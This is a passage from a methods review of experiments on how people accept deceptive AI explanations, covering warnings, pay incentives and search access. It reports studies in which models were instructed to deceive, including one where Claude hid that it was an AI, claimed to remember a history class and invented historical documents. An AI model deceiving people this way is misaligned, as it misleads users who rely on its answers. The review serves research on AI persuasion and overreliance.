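That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that online participants accept deceptive explanations to please the researcher. It is much weaker evidence against the conversational account, because someone who has learned the hypothesis can still assume the information on the screen is relevant and true. Testing that assumption requires changing who supplies the information or how the researcher describes it, as in the experiment with Hans K.

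### Participants who expect a trick

Experiments may also make people more suspicious than they would be at home. Orne found that students distrusted psychologists even when the psychologists were honest. One student said, "Psychologists always lie!" Orne also suspected that when a study's purpose becomes too obvious, participants try hard to avoid confirming it.

Paid study participants have more experience than most people of being misled by researchers. The nearly 1,200 people in the MIT experiment learned from the debriefing that the AI had misled them, and they may remember that in their next study with an AI. Mummolo and Peterson cite earlier findings that experienced online participants show smaller treatment effects than newcomers, which would be odd if those with experience were eager to help researchers. De Quidt and colleagues note that suspicion can also undermine the bounding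 method, because participants who habitually second-guess researchers may ignore the stated expectations, making the bounds invalid.

None of the 44 students in the Hans K. experiment doubted the cover story, including the part about the computer. However, they were visitors to a psychology department's open house and probably had much less experience with experiments than a regular Prolific participant.

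Someone asking a chatbot about a headline at home has little reason to suspect that a researcher has planted a false answer. If Prolific participants often suspect this, these experiments underestimate how readily ordinary users accept deceptive explanations, and perhaps honest ones too. Some participants could also be too suspicious and others too trusting, which would partly cancel out in the average.

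### An experiment that warned people

Liu and colleagues published what they told participants in their quiz experiments. They said a partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and warned that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". With that warning, they withdrew part of the usual guarantee that a researcher's information is relevant and true.

The first experiment recruited 888 quiz takers on Prolific. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 354 chatted with another participant who acted as the persuader. The questions included trivia, forecasts (such as whether the S&P 500 would rise) and "illusion" questions with one option that was often made up, such as whether the first person on the moon was Neil or Lassie Armstrong. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers and were not allowed to search. The human persuaders earned more when their partner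 chose the answer they were arguing for, so Claude was compared with people who had a financial reason to persuade.

The follow-up used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It included a group of participants who worked alone, but no new human persuaders.

| Persuader | Deference to false arguments | Deference to honest arguments | Accuracy after false arguments | Accuracy after honest arguments | Accuracy alone |
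| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 35.4% | 85.1% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7% | 88.6% | 55.1% | 82.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 34.7% | 91.9% | 57.8% | 83.6% | 75.3% |

Claude misled people 10.3 percentage points more often than the human persuaders did. The introduction can't have caused this difference, since both groups of quiz takers received the same one. The human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they were honest and lowered it by the same amount when they were deceptive.

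On the trivia and illusion questions that both experiments used, people followed false arguments 34.7% of the time when they came from DeepSeek and 28.2% when they came from humans. DeepSeek's rate looks no higher than the human rate in the table, but those two figures cover different questions. For honest arguments, the difference was not statistically significant. The human figures come from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one with Claude.

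DeepSeek's false arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, and its honest ones raised it by 8.3. As with Claude, much of this 9.2-point difference may reflect the limited room for improvement, since the honest arguments produced about 34% of the largest possible gain and the false ones about 23% of the largest possible loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using harder questions, on which accuracy starts near 50%.

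The reason Claude was more persuasive than people is less clear. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for humans, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's nearly eight-point advantage in overall deference. Nobody randomized the style, so the words may just accompany something else in Claude's writing that people found convincing.

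The researchers also instructed Claude to hide its role, write casually and make occasional typos. It told one quiz taker "i remember studying this in my history of science class" while arguing that Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle*. When another quiz taker asked which historical documents showed that Luther was the reformer's first name, Claude invented monastery registers and early letters. Ordinary chatbot users can also ask follow-up questions, but they know that an AI is answering. These quiz takers had to guess, and Claude's claim to remember a class might well have made it seem human.

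The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because every quiz taker with a partner received it. Bless and colleagues predicted that such a warning would make people rely less on both relevant and irrelevant information. If they are right, quiz takers would defer more to both honest and deceptive arguments without the warning.

### Why the two experiments cannot settle the question of wording

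Accuracy fell by 15.1 points in the quiz and 14 points in the MIT experiment, for which no published material mentions a warning. These similar drops are not enough to conclude that warnings make no difference.

But the model, the format, the topics and the pay differed too, and "accuracy" means something different for a slider than for a choice between two answers. The warning might have kept Claude's better arguments from lowering accuracy in the quiz even further, or it might have had no effect.

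### Changing only the description of the AI

A cleaner test keeps the AI the same and randomizes what people hear about it. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT experimenters, and other colleagues had about 300 people chat with a mental health companion. They told some that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and some that it had no motives. People who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with a GPT-3 chatbot than with a simpler one. However, the study measured impressions of the companion, and people can trust a system in general while rejecting a particular false claim.

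Labels on persuasive text have had less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, credited to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. Most people believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how far they changed their views.

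The contrast between these studies suggests that describing motives may matter more than describing authorship, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Neither covers the case of most interest here. A policy argument is a matter of opinion, and telling readers "an AI wrote this" doesn't warn them that the text may be false. The notice in the quiz comes closer to such a warning. An easy extension would be to have everyone chat with the same model and randomize who sees that one sentence.

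### Don't commercial chatbots have authority too?

One reply is that companies also introduce their products in flattering terms, calling them assistants, advertising their abilities and putting a well-known name on them. On this view, asking participants to "collaborate" with an AI reproduces a feature of ordinary use, and a neutral introduction would be less realistic.

The reply has some merit for assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. People choose them because they expect useful answers, so an experiment that removes every sign of a reputable source could underestimate how much users defer to them. But a company endorses its product in general, often with a notice that it can make mistakes. In an experiment, the researcher has placed a specific explanation next to a specific claim, which gives participants a stronger reason to think that explanation is relevant. Regular users also have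 their own experience with a chatbot, including the times it was wrong, whereas participants using an unnamed system can judge it only by how it was introduced.

The reply fails for other situations, such as a propagandist's bot, which has neither a company nor a university behind it. An introduction that presents the AI as a partner will probably give too high an estimate for that case. Schwarz and colleagues made a related point about their own students, who made errors because they trusted a source that would normally deserve it. How sensible it is to trust a chatbot in the same way depends on how often the chatbot is right.

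### Better designs

The simplest improvement is to publish the full instructions and keep them neutral. "You will read statements, and text that an AI system wrote about them" gives participants the facts they need. Words such as "assistant", "partner" and "collaborate" add an endorsement, so they belong in an experiment only if real users would also see one.

Since real situations vary, a researcher can randomize what participants are told about the text. One group might read that it comes from a popular commercial assistant, another that it comes from an unknown account, and a third that the AI may argue for false claims. Each of these groups should see both honest and deceptive explanations, so that the researcher can distinguish better judgment from general distrust. A separate comparison group should see no AI text.

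Such an experiment needs many participants. If scores varied as much as they did in the Claude quiz, with 354 people per description, the difference between two deceptive net shifts would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The experiment would then detect a wording effect of 6.6 points four times out of five. Detecting a three-point effect equally often would take about 1,700 people per description.

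A researcher can test for demand effects in the same study by telling some randomly chosen participants to expect larger changes in the ratings than usual, and others to expect smaller ones. De Quidt and colleagues phrased such statements as expectations about "participants who are shown these instructions", which kept the statements true in both groups. Giving the statements both to people who see explanations and to people who see only verdicts would put bounds on what the explanation adds.

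It also helps to ask participants, before the debriefing, what they think the study is about. Orne recommended this but warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide what they guessed because knowing too much might disqualify them, and researchers don't press because they want to keep the data. A multiple-choice question with a promise that the answer won't affect pay reduces the problem. When Mummolo and Peterson gave people who had received no hints six or seven hypotheses to choose from, 33% picked the right one, about twice the rate expected from random guessing.

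## Checking what participants gained by being right

Even participants who don't want to please the researcher must decide how much effort to give each AI answer. The MIT participants earned $10.82 an hour whether their ratings were right or wrong, so thinking harder about a headline brought them no extra money. A person asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together has much to gain from catching an error, but a person reading a claim that Michelle Obama has filed for divorce may have no more to gain than the MIT participants did.

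### When a check is worth the effort

A simple inequality describes the choice. Checking the AI's answer pays when

q × d × b > c

Here q is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would correct the error. The reward for a correct answer is b, and c is what the participant gives up to check, which is mostly time.

If a correct answer earns 20 cents, the participant thinks the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a check would correct 80% of the AI's errors, then a check is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 20 = 1.6 cents. At the MIT rate of pay, people earned about 0.3 cents a second, so it makes sense to spend about five seconds checking. If the participant thinks the AI is wrong half the time, a check is worth 8 cents, which justifies about 27 seconds.

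Under flat pay, b is zero, so checking earns a participant no extra money. If the researcher pays a fixed fee per session, checking lowers the participant's hourly earnings. People may still check because they are curious, like being right or feel they owe the researcher honest work. Those motives can be strong, but they vary from person to person and researchers rarely measure them.

A check can also do harm, if people talk themselves out of a right answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a version of the inequality that allows for this. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone, and solving it alone pays when

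(own accuracy − AI's accuracy) × (reward + penalty) > cost of effort

The two versions agree once spoiled answers are counted. In the example above, checking corrects 8% of all answers. If it also spoils 5% of the answers the AI got right, the gain shrinks by 4.5 percentage points to 3.5, which is worth only 0.7 cents. The penalty matters because correcting a wrong answer both avoids the penalty and earns the reward.

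Holstein and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational person may follow an AI that is less accurate than they are, because the improvement in accuracy from using their own judgment isn't worth the effort. So a participant on flat pay who accepts a false claim may not have thought about it, and their acceptance doesn't show that the explanation was convincing.

The inequality also implies that a bonus has little effect on people who fully trust the AI (q near zero) or who have no means of finding its mistakes (d near zero). Careful thought can expose an error in arithmetic, but it does little to help someone spot an invented bus tour with a stop in Raleigh without looking it up. Puzzle experiments may therefore overstate how much pay would affect people's judgments of news headlines.

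### How common flat pay is

In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from an AI. Fifty-two reported paying bonuses, but some of those bonuses were unrelated to accuracy, such as a fixed sum for finishing a survey. Of the other 45, eight give no information about pay, so a few may have paid bonuses too. Around half of the studies probably gave participants no financial reason to be right.

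Researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb, and only 12 of the 97 papers discuss how incentives might have affected the results. Flat pay like that in the MIT experiment is common in the studies reviewed, but the review covers AI-assisted decisions in general, and experiments on deceptive explanations may differ.

### Paying people more to solve a maze

The best-known test of the cost-benefit account predates chatbots becoming the usual subject of such research. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people choose strategically whether to engage with an AI's explanation. Earlier researchers had often attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

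Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Participants first practiced with the AI and learned after each maze whether they had been right, so they could notice that it made mistakes.

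In most of the experiments, participants earned a flat $4 for 20 minutes. The fourth experiment, with 114 people and the largest mazes, varied the reward. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. For someone who thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time and would catch 80% of its errors, checking an answer adds an expected 0.16 cents at the lower rate and 8 cents at the higher one. At $12 an hour, a person earns those amounts in about half a second and 24 seconds, respectively.

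People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when more money was at stake. The estimated reduction was 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46), apparently in log-odds. If so, someone who accepted half of the AI's wrong answers with one cent at stake would accept about 28% of them with 50 cents at stake, with a plausible range of 19% to 40%.

Showing the highlighted path had a much larger effect in the same experiment, 2.47 on the same scale. Participants could follow the line with their eyes and see it cross a wall, which is far quicker than solving a large maze. Making the answer easier to check had a larger effect than multiplying the reward by 50. In another of the experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right..."), and participants accepted wrong answers about as often as participants who got no explanation. A deceptive explanation of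 a headline is probably about as hard to check as the written directions, or harder, since nothing in it marks the point where it goes wrong.

The pay result has two limits. First, every participant worked at both rates, a design the researchers chose because people judge a payment by comparing it with others. Someone who earned only 1 cent per maze might have slacked off less than someone who knew that other mazes paid 50 cents. Second, the researchers measured only how often people accepted wrong answers. Without results for people working alone at each rate, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from resisting the AI and how much from solving mazes better.

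### A bonus that made little difference

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a bonus on a task much closer to judging headlines. Prolific workers rated whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate, and could research the claims online. Some worked alone, and others saw output from an AI fact-checker. Anyone who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate, which doubled their pay.

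The reported results cover sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. People working alone were 67.3% accurate without the bonus and 68.9% accurate with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just statistically significant. With or without the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse on these sentences than people working alone. So the bonus may have helped people judge difficult sentences on their own, but it didn't keep people from being misled by wrong explanations.

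One possible reason is that raters had to reach 80% accuracy to earn the bonus, so an extra check helped only if it might lift them over that threshold. Average accuracy on these sentences was around 70%, so many raters may have had little hope of reaching 80%, and without feedback they couldn't tell how close they were. They had also already heard why fact-checking matters and that the AI could be wrong, so the bonus may have had less to add. Finally, Jain and colleagues ran the versions with both the AI and the bonus a week after the others, so differences between the groups of raters could have hidden a modest effect.

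### Pay and feedback together

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested incentives with a real language model. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

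Each question came with an optional chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. The rationales for wrong answers are deceptive explanations, and participants, like ordinary chatbot users, saw them only if they asked the assistant for help.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without the assistant answered 45.8% of questions correctly. With the assistant available, people got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

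In the third experiment, 450 Prolific participants either received no bonus or earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. Those with the bonus also learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they had requested from the assistant, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they hadn't become suspicious of everything it wrote.

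Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so the effect can't be attributed to the money alone. The feedback alone could have had a large effect, because it let people find out that half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Someone who at first thought the AI was wrong 10% of the time, then learned it was wrong half the time, would expect to gain five times as much from checking an answer, with the same 20 cents at stake. Ordinary chatbot users rarely get such prompt and reliable corrections.

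The doubled override rate also gives too favorable an impression. Everyone answered one randomly placed question without the assistant, and accuracy on that question rose too, so it is possible to work out the net shifts:

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
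| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Net shift from honest explanations | +26.1 points | +16.8 points |
| Net shift from deceptive explanations | −11.7 points | −18.7 points |

Bonuses and feedback made people more accurate when the assistant was wrong, but improved their unaided accuracy even more. The harm from deceptive explanations therefore grew from 11.7 points to 18.7. The 7-point increase has a standard error of roughly 5, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank.

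Both shifts changed, in large part, because the two groups had different starting points. Deceptive explanations spoiled about 28% of the answers that people would otherwise have got right without the bonus and feedback, and 29% with them. Honest explanations corrected 45% of the answers that would have been wrong in one group and 47% in the other. On this measure, people with the bonus and feedback were about as easy to mislead as people without them, although they were much better at the puzzles. They presumably overrode the assistant more often because they more often knew the answer.

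### Less time to check

The inequality also predicts that people will check less when checking is harder. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question and others unlimited time. The time limit lowered accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%, and accuracy with it from 51.9% to 38.9%.

Under time pressure, people who consulted the assistant did not follow its wrong answers more often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit), but they were less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, successful corrections fell by about 12 points, to 6.2% of the wrong answers people had requested. Cases in which people replaced the AI's wrong answer with another wrong one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. In the inequality, the time limit seems mainly to have lowered d, the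 chance that a check succeeds. An override rate alone would not have shown this, because it counts a wrong replacement as a success.

### Changing only the stakes

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran a cleaner test of the effect of money in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked Prolific participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that a language model was unlikely to answer correctly, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Its short answers sometimes included invented supporting detail, such as the claim that a character drove a 2007 Fiat 500 that reflected her "practical and resourceful nature".

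In three of the experiments, each with 812 to 853 people, the researchers randomly varied whether participants had access to the AI and whether their answers affected their pay. With these stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing. Participants with access chose whether to see the AI's answer in the first two of these experiments and saw it automatically in the third. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

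| Experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes | Loss from AI, no stakes | Loss from AI, stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI on request, stakes explained once | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| AI on request, stakes repeated | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 11 |
| AI shown automatically, stakes repeated | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 | 20 | 13 |

Stakes reduced the damage from the AI by about a third in the second and third experiments, but in the first the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. These analyses were exploratory, though the two larger reductions were very similar. Stakes also made people request the AI's answer slightly less often in the first experiment (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44) and the second (4.53 instead of 5.27).

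Most of the AI's harmful effect remained when people had a stake in being right. In the experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people without stakes got 92% of questions wrong with the AI and 38% wrong without it. With stakes, they got 79% and 34% wrong. The AI therefore raised the error rate by 54 percentage points without stakes and by 45 with them.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would lead more people to answer "I don't know", and that access to the AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this weakening in any of the three experiments. AI access nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers whether or not money was at stake. In the last experiment, these answers fell from 35% to 1% without stakes and from 39% to 7% with them.

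This could be rational. With equal rewards and penalties, answering has a positive expected return whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who trusted the AI would answer at any level of stakes, because their mistake was in estimating q. People also can't recall a turtle's color by trying harder, which would explain why higher stakes didn't improve unaided accuracy in the second and third experiments. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers, but if many people had used a search engine because of the money, unaided accuracy should have risen.

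The film questions are thus more like news headlines than puzzles are, because answering them depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. However, almost all of the AI's answers were wrong, so the experiments can't show whether stakes would have changed how people responded to honest explanations. The AI also gave little argument for its answers and mostly just stated them with confidence.

Together, these experiments suggest that paying people for accuracy makes them somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer, but doesn't fully protect them. Participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* earned more for correct quiz answers, yet Claude's false arguments still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. Flat pay probably makes people defer somewhat more, but it can't be the main reason that deceptive explanations work.

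### Can cents stand for health, money or reputation?

The largest guaranteed payment for a single correct answer in these experiments was 50 cents, and the bigger prizes were an extra hour's pay and a chance to win $20. Marcoccia and colleagues describe their own incentives as modest and say it is unknown whether larger or reputational stakes would have more effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize to high-stakes decisions. An experiment quoted by Kaur and colleagues found that, over a limited range of amounts, the amount at stake had no effect on how much people trusted a model.

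The inequality suggests that a large stake should matter a great deal. If an error would cost $100, and the earlier figures for q and d still apply, a check is worth $8, or about 44 minutes' pay at the MIT rate. A person who reasoned this way about a medical question would look for a second source, and an experiment that paid in cents would greatly overstate their deference.

However, people may not reason this way. A bonus is explicit, certain and arrives soon after the task. The harm from a false belief about a medicine or a pension may come years later, and the person may never trace it to the chatbot's answer. People who don't notice that a lot is at stake won't check the answer for that reason.

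Real stakes can also make people hope for a particular answer. Someone worried about a lump may want to read that it is harmless, and an investor may want to hear that a falling share will recover. A bonus for answering correctly about a stranger's lump doesn't create that hope. Reputational stakes are mixed, because sharing a false headline can embarrass a person in front of some friends and win approval from others. In these situations, experiments with small bonuses could underestimate how readily people accept a false explanation they want to be true.

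Flat pay may match casual reading better than an accuracy bonus does. People earn nothing for correctly judging headlines in a news feed, so a bonus would make participants more careful than those readers are. The MIT experiment's pay is therefore a smaller problem for conclusions about social media bots than for conclusions about medical advice. The match is still imperfect, because casual readers can skip a headline and the MIT participants had to rate every one. The comparison also doesn't extend to professionals whose jobs depend on being right.

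### Why researchers rarely test the effect on the gap

The experiments above provide more evidence about incentives' effect on deference to false answers than about their effect on the deceptive-honest gap, partly because an effect on the gap takes far more data to detect.

Suppose each participant sees one explanation, either deceptive or honest, and the outcome is whether they adopt the AI's verdict. Suppose also that the rate of adoption is about 10 percentage points higher for deceptive explanations. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of about 0.24 when its rate is near 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about

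7.85 × (2 × 0.24) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 380 people per group

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The total is about 760 people.

Now suppose the researcher wants to know whether accuracy pay halves this difference, from 10 points to 5. That takes four groups (deceptive or honest explanations, with or without a bonus), and the quantity of interest is a difference between two differences. Its variance includes all four groups, and the effect to detect is only 5 points:

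7.85 × (4 × 0.24) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 3,000 people per group

That is about 12,000 people, 16 times as many as before. Even if the bonus removed the difference entirely, the researcher would need about 750 people per group to detect this. Measuring net shifts also requires separate groups without AI, which would raise the total further.

Studies need far fewer participants when each person judges several claims. If each person judges 20 claims and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the requirement falls from 3,000 people per group to roughly 440. Showing everyone both deceptive and honest explanations can reduce it further, because each person's answers can then be compared across the two conditions. But recruiting more people can't make up for a small set of claims, such as the MIT experiment's 11 false headlines.

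These numbers matter when interpreting a null result. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, which comes closest to testing this question, pay had no detectable effect on the gap between right and wrong AI verdicts. That result is compatible with either no effect or a moderate one, so a confidence interval is more informative than a statement that the difference was not significant.

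### Better designs

The most useful change is to randomize the stakes. Researchers could pay some participants a flat rate, others a small bonus per correct answer, and others a bonus large enough to justify several minutes of checking. If deference barely changes across this range, flat pay probably isn't distorting the results much. If deference falls steeply as the stakes rise, the researchers have to say which level of stakes resembles the situation of interest. To keep costs down, they can pay a large bonus for a correct answer on one randomly chosen question. A $20 bonus on one question out of 20 costs at most $20 per person, although participants may care less about a 1-in-20 chance of $20 than about a certain dollar.

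An experiment that varies pay needs a group without AI at each level of pay. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, unaided accuracy rose by almost 22 points with bonuses and feedback. Without that comparison, people would have seemed much harder to mislead, judging by how often they overrode the AI. Researchers should hold feedback until the end of the session or randomize it separately from pay.

The reward should depend on accuracy alone. Holstein and colleagues ran an experiment with 180 people in which an AI suggested labels for distorted images, and offered 120 of them extra pay for solving problems independently. A fixed bonus for correct independent answers cut the share of AI suggestions that people openly accepted from 50.5% to 13.0%. But for 45.4% of answers in this group, participants chose to solve the problem themselves and then submitted the AI's label, compared with 17.3% in the group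 without the bonus. Accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Paying people to disagree with an AI in an experiment on deceptive explanations could likewise lead them to override it more often without judging any better.

Ratings on a scale need a payment rule that rewards people for stating what they believe. If a researcher pays in proportion to how close a rating is to the truth, someone who is 70% sure that a headline is true earns the most, on average, by answering 100%. A rule based on the Brier score, which penalizes the squared distance from the truth, avoids this. With a maximum of 20 cents, a person who is 70% sure earns 15.8 cents on average by answering 70% and 14 cents by answering 100%. Participants don't need to understand the arithmetic if the instructions explain that honest answers earn the most.

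Participants have to understand and remember the rule, whatever it is. Researchers can easily help with a short comprehension question before the task and a reminder beside each item. Recording how long people spend on each item also helps show how a bonus affected them. If a bonus raises accuracy and people take longer, they probably checked more. If accuracy rises but they take no longer, the bonus may only have changed which answer they chose to report.

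## Checking whether participants could look things up

An accuracy bonus is of limited use when participants can't look up the facts. Search access means whether participants are allowed and able to consult other sources before they answer. An experiment described as "no search" could have used any of four rules.

Researchers may forbid searching, as Liu and colleagues did in their quiz. The result then shows how persuasive the AI is to people who have no other source of information.

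They may leave searching unmentioned, as the MIT researchers may have done. Some participants may then search while others assume they shouldn't.

An experiment may let participants search without rewarding them for it. Jain and colleagues let raters research claims online, but raters in the version without a bonus earned nothing extra by doing so. If few people search when it earns them nothing, the reason may be flat pay rather than trust in the AI.

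Finally, researchers may supply sources inside the study, such as passages or links beside the AI's answer. Checking then takes much less effort, and participants don't have to think of searching or choose the search terms.

### Searching that researchers don't see

Online participants can look things up in another tab or on a phone, even if the instructions tell them not to. Survey researchers have studied this problem for years because looking up answers spoils tests of political knowledge.

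Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, collected data from ten samples and asked people, right after a set of factual questions, whether they had got help from the internet or another person. Between 24% and 41% of students admitted it, compared with 13% to 14% of university staff and members of national survey panels, and 4% to 7% of Mechanical Turk workers. Clifford and Jerit think Mechanical Turk workers search less because they lose money whenever they stop to look something up. Prolific participants face a similar trade-off, so their rate may also be low.

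People don't always admit to searching, however. DeBell, in *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, used "catch questions", which are so obscure that anyone who answers correctly almost certainly looked up the answer. One asked for the year the US Supreme Court decided *Geer v. Connecticut*. In four surveys, between 17% and 29% of people who had received no instruction about searching answered a catch question correctly. In one of the surveys, a quarter of those who had looked up the answer denied it, although nobody had asked them not to search.

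DeBell also cites an earlier study in which 25% of Mechanical Turk workers answered catch questions correctly, far more than the 4% to 7% who admitted to Clifford and Jerit that they had searched. To check whether workers were hiding their searches, Clifford and Jerit asked some of them to promise not to look anything up. If many had been searching, the promise should have lowered their scores, but it did not. However, the test had only 300 people and four questions, so it could have missed a modest amount of searching.

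Researchers can use browsing records to check whether participants looked up answers, instead of relying on them to admit it. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, matched the answers of 685 Germans to records of the web pages they visited during a series of surveys. 23% had looked up at least one answer, though the rate for any single item was between 0% and 12%. The lowest published estimate comes from YouGov's *The Myth of Cheating on Self-Completed Surveys* (2012). Researchers downloaded the browser histories from participants' computers after each interview and found that only 2 of 505 people had looked up answers. People may search less when they expect someone to inspect their computer.

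In an experiment on deceptive explanations, the share of answers that participants look up matters more than the share of participants who ever search. Suppose participants secretly look up 5% of claims, and each search completely cancels the AI's effect. A true net shift of 15.8 points would then appear as about 15 points, a negligible difference.

Hidden searching distorts the results more if it is more common among people without an AI, which is plausible because people with an AI already have an answer in front of them. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, the apparent harm from deceptive arguments was 2.9 points larger than the apparent benefit of honest ones. Both were measured against the accuracy of people working alone, so each extra point of unaided accuracy widens the gap by two points. If the people working alone had broken the rule and looked up 5% of their answers, and the others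 had looked up none, unaided accuracy would have been about 1.5 points too high, enough to create the entire gap.

### Does asking people not to search work?

Clifford and Jerit tested three additions to a standard survey introduction on 845 students. Without any addition, 41% admitted looking up answers. The figure was 22% when the researchers asked students not to look up answers and explained that many people can't remember them, 16% when each question had a 30-second timer, and 9.5% when students had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether they would work without outside help. Average scores also fell, from 5.1 out of eight to between 4.3 and 4.5, so the students were searching less and not just admitting it less.

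DeBell's catch questions give a somewhat different ranking. A strongly worded instruction alone cut searching by about two-thirds, for example from 18.1% to 5.6% on the *Geer* question. Adding a promise had no consistent further effect. The lowest rate, 3%, came from combining the instruction and the promise with a reminder to anyone who had just looked something up. Forbidding search also made people less honest about whether they had searched. In one survey, 44% of those who searched despite the instruction denied doing so.

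Munzert and colleagues ran a similar study in the United States, but first asked participants to promise not to look up answers. Only four of 409 people looked anything up, and none of the four admitted it. The researchers didn't randomize the promise, and the questions differed from the German ones, so the promise may not explain the low rate.

A clear ban such as the one in the quiz therefore probably stops most participants from searching. When researchers don't mention searching, as may have happened in the MIT experiment, anywhere from a few percent to about a quarter of participants could search at least once.

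### Search results beside an AI explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared search results with AI explanations. They recruited 80 people on Prolific and asked each to judge 20 claims, half of them true. The claims were hard to judge because other people had written them from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found on Wikipedia. A third group saw an explanation by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5). A fourth saw a "contrastive" pair of explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation. ChatGPT based its explanations on the same ten paragraphs and judged 78%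 of the claims correctly.

On average, explanations seemed as good as search results. People were 59% accurate with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. Explanations were also faster, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the paragraphs. But accuracy depended heavily on whether the single explanation was right:

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
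| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Search results | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Search results and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with seeing the claim alone, reading a correct ChatGPT explanation raised accuracy by 26 points, and reading a wrong one lowered it by 14. Search results helped less than ChatGPT's explanations when ChatGPT was right, but they didn't lower accuracy when it was wrong.

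Si and colleagues concluded that showing people both the explanation and the search results offered no advantage over search results alone. People who had both were 11 points less accurate than people who had only the search results when the explanation was wrong, and 8 points more accurate when it was right, but neither difference was statistically significant. People with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently did read the search results, yet when the explanation was wrong, more than half of their answers still agreed with it.

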